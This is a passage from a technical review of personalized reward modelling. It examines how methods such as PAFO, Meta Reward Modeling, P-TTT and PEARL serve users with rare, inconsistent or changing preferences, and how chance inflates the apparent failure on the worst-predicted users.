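Adding half of this to the starting weights gives (0.03, 0.03). The labels all agree and the step goes in the right direction, but both weights are still positive, so the model still ranks this user's responses the wrong way round. On a held-out comparison with a difference of (−0.3, −0.5), the probability of the user's choice rises from 0.40 to 0.49, which improves the log loss but leaves the prediction wrong.

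A second step on the same three comparisons would move the weights to about (−0.35, −0.35) and correct the prediction. But if most training users are close to the starting point, a second step mostly fits noise in their labels, so tuning by the developer or the outer loop will lead to smaller adjustments.

A prior that is right for the population has the same effect. Suppose users' weights on a feature are normally distributed with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and a new user's true weight is −0.5. About 2% of users have a weight this low or lower. Under the assumptions used earlier to estimate how many comparisons a user must give, an estimate that uses the prior has the right sign only 32% of the time after ten random comparisons, compared with 79% for an estimate from this user's labels alone. The prior reduces the average error over all users but increases the error for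 those far from the average.

Encoders and in-context models can learn a similar prior from how often each taste occurs in training. Suppose 2% of training users share a rare taste, the rest share a common one, and each of a newcomer's answers is four times as likely under the rare taste. An ideal model would need three such answers to assign the rare taste a higher probability than the common one, compared with one answer if the two tastes were equally common.

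P-TTT, the forward-pass method, doesn't give either taste a larger update, but the update still has to outweigh the original weights, which lean toward common tastes. P-TTT's results on UF-P-2 and UF-P-4 don't show how much this matters, because every type of user in those datasets is equally common.

### How much accuracy minority users lose

Some delay in recognizing a rare taste is unavoidable, but simulations suggest that existing methods lose far more accuracy than necessary. In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 PersonalLLM users, each of whom follows almost exactly one of the ten underlying reward models. A user's support rate is how often the other users would make the same choices, averaged over that user's comparisons. The 15 users with the lowest rates formed the minority.

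The second dataset, DSP, contains responses to the same prompts in five styles. Of 500 simulated users, 60% prefer the academic style and 25% the business style. The remaining 15%, split evenly among the other three styles, are the minority users. Each comparison pairs a response in the user's preferred style with one in another style chosen at random.

| Method | PersonalLLM, minority | PersonalLLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
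|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| VPL (encoder) | 50.3% | 86.7% | 30.9% | 77.2% |
| GPO (in-context) | 34.0% | 88.8% | 33.7% | 78.2% |
| Learned user identifiers | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| Identifiers, more weight on minority | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

Averaging accuracy over all users hides much of the loss for atypical users. On PersonalLLM, GPO was 2.6 points less accurate than the shared model over all users, but 22.7 points less accurate for the minority.

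Scores near 30% on DSP are about what a model would get by ignoring the user. Suppose a model ranks academic responses first, business responses second and the other three styles in no fixed order. For a user who prefers literary responses, the alternative is academic or business in half the comparisons, and the model gets all of those wrong. It gets half of the rest right by chance, so its accuracy is 25%.

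VPL and GPO scored close to the shared model for both groups on DSP, so they seem to have made little use of information about the user. Posterior collapse is one form of this general failure to adapt, which affects minority users most because the default predictions suit them least. Zhao, Ni and colleagues attribute the gap to the training loss, which adds up errors over all comparisons and so gives common tastes more influence. They cite *When Personalization Meets Reality* for the concern that training on unbalanced data leaves rare preferences poorly represented.

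### Combining specialists in one model

PAFO tries to help minority users without making predictions worse for anyone else. It has three steps:

1. Train a personalized reward model on everyone's comparisons. Common tastes dominate the data, so this model serves as the majority's specialist.
2. Make a copy for each minority group and continue training it on that group's comparisons alone.
3. Start a final model, the student, from one of the minority specialists and train it on everyone's data. For each comparison, the specialist for that user's group acts as the teacher.

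Let m_T be the teacher's score for the preferred response minus its score for the rejected one, and let m_S be the same difference for the student. The student minimizes

−α log σ(m_S) + (1 − α) × CE( σ(m_T), σ(m_S) )

The first term is the usual log loss. CE is the cross-entropy, which is lowest when the student gives the user's choice the same probability as the teacher does. Relative to the log loss, the second term scales a comparison's pull on the student by

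(σ(m_T) − σ(m_S)) / (1 − σ(m_S))

If the teacher gives the user's choice a probability of 0.7 and the student gives it 0.4, the factor is 0.5, and if the two agree, it is zero. The student therefore learns most from comparisons that a specialist predicts better than the student does. Zhao, Ni and colleagues use this factor to argue that training moves in a direction that helps every group, but they assume that the teacher never gives the user's choice a lower probability than the student does. That assumption fails on some of the comparisons a specialist gets wrong.

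The minority specialist alone reached 86.7% accuracy for the minority on PersonalLLM and 82.7% on DSP, which shows how much accuracy was available, but it reached only 74.5% and 49.4% for the majority. PAFO closed 29% of the gap between the identifier model and the minority specialist on PersonalLLM and 37% on DSP, with no loss for the majority. Using the majority's model as the only teacher gave minority accuracies of 71.3% on PersonalLLM and 69.6% on DSP, about the same as the identifier model, so giving each group its own teacher matters.

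The PersonalLLM figures come from only 300 test comparisons, 20 for each of 15 users. PAFO predicted 14 more of them correctly than the identifier model did, and five more than extra weighting did.

The PersonalLLM test users were also not new. The model had already learned a vector for each user's identifier from 20 of that user's training comparisons, and the test measured how well it predicted the same user's other choices. Zhao, Ni and colleagues emphasize that the finished model needs no group labels, but the learned vector can store which group a user belongs to, and a new user has no such vector. The model also receives examples of responses the user liked, and its accuracy rose when the input included one example instead of none. Using these examples could work for new users, but the paper doesn't test this separately on them.

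### Giving poorly predicted users more weight

Meta Reward Modeling tries to help atypical users without dividing people into groups. After the inner step, Cai and colleagues compute each training user's query loss, Lᵤ, and minimize

Σᵤ σ( (Lᵤ − τ) / γ ) × Lᵤ

The threshold τ separates users with high losses from the rest, and γ controls how sharply the weight changes around it. In the main experiments, half of each batch counts as hard to learn and γ is 0.5. If two users have losses of 0.3 and 0.7 and τ is 0.5, their weights are 0.40 and 0.60, so the poorly predicted user counts one and a half times as much.

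Each batch contains only two users, so "hard to learn" means harder than one other randomly chosen user. The paper defines a user's loss as a sum over comparisons. If the code also sums the loss, users with more comparisons will tend to count as harder even if the model predicts each of their choices just as well.

The next table gives the results for new users on PRISM. The last column shows the results that chance alone would produce if the model's true accuracy were 65% for every user and each user had ten test comparisons.

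| Users | With reweighting | Without | Chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% | 37.9% | 37.2% | 37.4% |
| Worst 20% | 43.9% | 43.5% | 43.7% |
| Worst 50% | 53.2% | 52.7% | 52.8% |
| All | 64.9% | 64.5% | 65.0% |

Reweighting raised accuracy by 0.7 points for the worst-predicted tenth of users and by 0.4 points for all users, with standard deviations of 0.4 to 0.9 points between splits, so this is weak evidence that it especially helps atypical users. Putting more emphasis on the hardest users didn't work better. In batches of eight, treating only the hardest tenth as hard to learn lowered overall accuracy, and it was less accurate for the worst-predicted users than treating the hardest fifth or half that way.

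### What the worst tenth measures

Cai and colleagues note that existing methods do worse than random guessing on the hardest PRISM users, and attribute this to atypical preferences. But choosing the users with the lowest test scores also selects users whose scores are low by chance. If the true accuracy were 65% for every user and each had ten test comparisons, 9.5% of users would still have four or fewer correct predictions. These users would make up nearly all of the worst tenth, although their preferences are no harder to predict than anyone else's.

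How much of the worst tenth's low score could be due to chance depends on the number of test comparisons per person, which Cai and colleagues don't report for PRISM. Raj's version of PRISM has 19 comparisons per person, so a test set with half of each person's data would have about ten. The number can't be much smaller, because with four, chance alone would lower the worst tenth's score to 21%, well below the measured 38%. With 20, chance alone would lower it only to 46%, so the measured 38% would show that the model really does predict some people worse than others.

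Researchers can remove this effect by splitting each user's test comparisons in half, then using one half to identify the worst tenth of users and the other to measure their accuracy. If their low scores were only bad luck, these users would score about 65% on the second half. On TL;DR, luck hardly affects individual scores, but the worst tenth of its 20 new users is only two people.

Results for groups of users need the same check. In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) present a language model that writes a description of the user's preferences and a scoring rubric before it scores each response. They clustered these descriptions into about 50 groups on PRISM. Accuracy ranged from 58.1% to 75.1% across the groups, with a standard deviation of 4.0 points. But the groups averaged only 155 samples and ranged from 18 to 930. If every group had 155 samples and the same true accuracy,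 chance alone would give a standard deviation of 3.8 points, and unequal group sizes would raise it further.

P-GenRM scored 65.2% averaged over clusters and 65.3% averaged over samples, so small clusters did about as well as large ones overall. This is some evidence that it works for small groups too. However, the clusters depend on the model's own descriptions, so if it describes someone with an unusual taste incorrectly, that person's comparisons may end up in a cluster of ordinary users.

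### Tastes the model cannot express

Better weighting can't help if the model has no way to represent what a person cares about. For example, Cleo cares only about whether an answer cites sources, but the model measures only brevity and formality. If citing sources is unrelated to those two qualities, the best weights for her are both zero. With more comparisons from her, the model could learn that brevity and formality don't matter to her, but not that sources do.

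If longer answers usually contain more sources, the reward model will learn that Cleo likes long answers. Its predictions on ordinary responses will still be fairly good. But a language model trained on its scores can produce long answers without sources, which she has no reason to like.

The four ways of adapting differ in how much they can express:

- Gradient steps on a few weights can only mix the shared reward functions. Adapting earlier layers could change the features, but needs more comparisons.
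- An encoder gives every user some vector, however unfamiliar the history, and the reward model can respond only to differences between vectors that it learned to use in training.
- In-context conditioning has the widest range in principle, because a language model already represents qualities such as citing sources. Whether it connects them with the user's labels depends on the model and its training.
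- P-TTT can store any difference between preferred and rejected responses that appears in its activations. If citing sources is one of them, it could in principle learn Cleo's taste, but training across users may have suppressed differences that mattered to nobody else.

Barreto and colleagues tested whether two large language models from 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, could infer unusual tastes, such as a liking for adverbs, from examples in the input. Given ten of a simulated user's comparisons, both models predicted choices no better than chance and far less accurately than the researchers' own model. Current language models may do better, but the result shows that a model that can identify adverbs may still fail to infer a user's preference for them.

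Barreto and colleagues also tested users whose exact preferences were absent from training. They used existing reward models as simulated users, eight on UltraFeedback and ten on PersonalLLM. Each simulated user in turn served as the new user and supplied 50 comparisons, while the others provided the training data. In most cases, their model matched or significantly beat both a shared model and a shared model with a refitted last layer.

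This shows that learned features can fit a somewhat different taste. But the reward models had all learned from human preferences, and they agreed so often that Barreto and colleagues kept only comparisons on which at least three disagreed with the majority. A held-out reward model may weigh familiar qualities differently, whereas Cleo cares about a quality that the features omit.

### Inconsistent answers

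Contradictory labels do little damage when a model treats them as evidence of uncertainty. In the two-feature model, suppose a user picks a brief response once and a long one the next time, with feature differences of (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The model gave the second choice a lower probability, so that choice has a larger effect on the gradient. One gradient step moves the brevity weight from 0.5 to 0.38, which makes the model less confident that the user prefers brevity.

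In P-TTT, two opposite choices between the same responses cancel exactly, leaving the model's predictions and confidence as they were before either choice. VRF's encoder combines comparisons into an estimate whose variance doesn't depend on whether the comparisons agree. How an in-context model handles contradictions depends on its training. FSPO's simulated users rarely contradict themselves, so training on them does little to teach the model that a label may be a mistake.

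With few comparisons, random answers can easily look like a preference. Even with many, the two-feature model can't distinguish Cleo from a person who answers at random, because it can predict neither. The system can separate them by repeating four earlier comparisons with the responses in the opposite order. A person choosing at random would repeat all four choices only one time in 16, whereas Cleo would repeat them all if the responses in each pair differed in their sources. The developer could infer from her consistency that the model lacks a feature.

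The difference between unusual and inconsistent users matters for any method that gives poorly predicted users more weight. Cai and colleagues describe hard-to-learn users as people with "unique or inconsistent feedback", and their formula treats both alike. For someone who chooses at random between two responses, no model can achieve an expected log loss below 0.69. A consistent user's loss and extra weight both fall as the model learns that person's taste. The random user's loss stays high, so the extra weight remains throughout training. The shared functions may then fit noise at the expense of people whose tastes the model could have learned.

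A safer rule would weight users by how much their loss could still fall. PAFO approximates this by giving a comparison more influence when a specialist predicts it better than the student does. A specialist for people who answer at random should predict probabilities near 0.5, so the student would learn little from it. But if the specialist has memorized those people's training labels, it will pass the noise on to the student.

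### Preferences that change

When a person's preferences change, comparisons that used to help become misleading. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026) tested this in *PEARL* with PRISM ratings. A small reward model, trained on part of each person's data, repeatedly picks one of four recorded responses to a prompt and receives the user's rating of only that response. To simulate a change in preferences, they inverted all the ratings of a randomly chosen share of users after the initial training, so that the response each of these users had rated highest became the lowest rated.

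PEARL tracks how wrong its recent predictions have been for each user. With ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, it updates the error ε after each rating:

ε ← 0.3 × ε + 0.7 × |actual rating − predicted rating|

If ε is 0.1 and the next prediction is off by 0.6, ε jumps to 0.45. The model then picks the response with the highest value of

predicted rating + 4 × ε × uncertainty

PEARL picks the response with the highest predicted user rating when its predictions are accurate and ε is small, but tries responses with less certain predicted ratings when its predictions are poor.

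The uncertainty term depends on how much data the model has about similar responses. In standard methods, it never rises as ratings arrive, so it can stay low for a preference that the user no longer has. PEARL raises it when a prediction error exceeds the recent average for that user, but only for responses with features similar to the one that produced the error. A person who stops wanting short answers may still want accurate ones, and this rule keeps what the model has learned about accuracy.

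The table shows the average rating of the chosen responses after ten passes through the data. "Updates only" means the model keeps learning but always picks the response with the highest predicted rating.

| Users with inverted ratings | No updates | Updates only | PEARL | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.664 | 0.684 | 0.681 | 0.554 |
| 25% | 0.604 | 0.631 | 0.651 | 0.548 |
| 50% | 0.541 | 0.601 | 0.641 | 0.542 |
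| 75% | 0.480 | 0.621 | 0.667 | 0.537 |

Without updates, the model did no better than random choice when half the users changed, and worse when three-quarters did. Updating accounted for most of the recovery. With half the users changed, PEARL scored 0.641, compared with 0.616 without its rule for raising uncertainty. A method that kept only the latest 1,000 observations, and so discarded still-valid preferences along with old ones, scored 0.560.

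Recovery in this experiment is much slower than the jump in ε suggests. Each user has only about 3.3 interactions, and the system goes through them ten times. After one pass, PEARL scored 0.004 higher than updates alone when half the users had changed, which was not statistically significant, and 0.013 lower when a quarter had changed. Real users would not answer the same questions ten times, so the final scores are weak evidence of how quickly a service would recover.

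PEARL also barely helped the third of users whom the model had predicted worst before the change. For the best-predicted third, it gained 3.9 points over updates alone when half the users changed. A sudden rise in error is easy to notice only if predictions used to be good. The method therefore helps people who become atypical more than those who were atypical from the start.

Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy also tested versions of Meta Reward Modeling and VRF with the shared reward functions frozen. When half the users changed, these scored 0.554 and 0.544, barely above random choice. Meta Reward Modeling can represent a complete reversal, because changing the sign of both weights reverses every ranking. It may have scored poorly because small steps from the old weights didn't reach the reversed ones, as in the example of the user who dislikes both brevity and formality.

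Changing preferences are a particular problem for GPO and encoders that ignore the order of comparisons. If a user preferred short answers in ten old comparisons and long ones in ten new ones, these models can't distinguish the current preference from the old one. Developers could add the date to each comparison or drop the oldest ones. A system that refits weights by gradient descent can also restart from the meta-learned values and use only recent comparisons.

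P-TTT stores only a sum, but it could shrink that sum before adding each new comparison. If it multiplied the sum by 0.9 each time and a user reversed a preference after ten equally informative comparisons, five new comparisons would outweigh the old ones, instead of the 11 needed without shrinking. The drawback is that the sum would never hold more than the equivalent of ten comparisons, even for users whose tastes don't change.

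### Detecting a poor fit and falling back

A service can check how well the adapted model fits a user without setting any comparisons aside if it predicts each choice before learning from it. It makes one prediction with the adapted model and one with the shared model, then shifts weight toward the model that assigned the higher probability to the user's actual choice. Suppose both models start with equal weight, and the adapted model gives each of the user's choices a probability of 0.4 while the shared model gives it 0.6. Each choice multiplies the adapted model's odds by two-thirds, so after five choices its weight is down to 12%.

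But the shared model is a poor fallback for many of the users who need one. It correctly predicted only 31.5% of the choices of DSP's minority users, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. The system could therefore include a third, neutral model that gives both responses a probability of 0.5. Suppose the adapted model gives each of a user's choices a probability of 0.45 and the shared model gives each 0.38. After ten choices, the neutral model would have 71% of the weight and the shared model less than 5%.

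When the neutral model dominates, different responses get nearly equal personal scores, so the KL penalty in reinforcement learning keeps the language model close to its usual behavior. The system could also ask the user to describe their preferences in words, or to compare responses that differ in qualities it hasn't yet asked about. The system should apply the neutral model only to matters of taste, because indifference between a correct medicine dose and a wrong one would be dangerous.

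PEARL has a more gradual fallback. It multiplies a user's learned vector by 1 − ε, so when its errors are large, it relies more on the person's answers to PRISM's opening survey. However, the survey is only a rough guide to behavior. If stated preferences shaped ratings, users who said they cared more about a quality should be harder to predict after their ratings were inverted. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy tested this and found correlations between 0.13 and 0.18 for helpfulness, fluency and factuality, and close to zero for creativity and personalization.

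Relying on similar users also has limits. P-GenRM can score a response with rubrics inferred from the target user, from similar users or from both. On PRISM, 16 rubrics from the user and eight from similar users gave accuracy of 68.1%. Using 16 from similar users lowered accuracy to 64.6%, perhaps because the added users were less similar. Rubrics from eight similar users alone gave 57.7%, compared with 65.3% for a single rubric from the user. A user with rare tastes may have no close matches, so other users' rubrics could be even less accurate.
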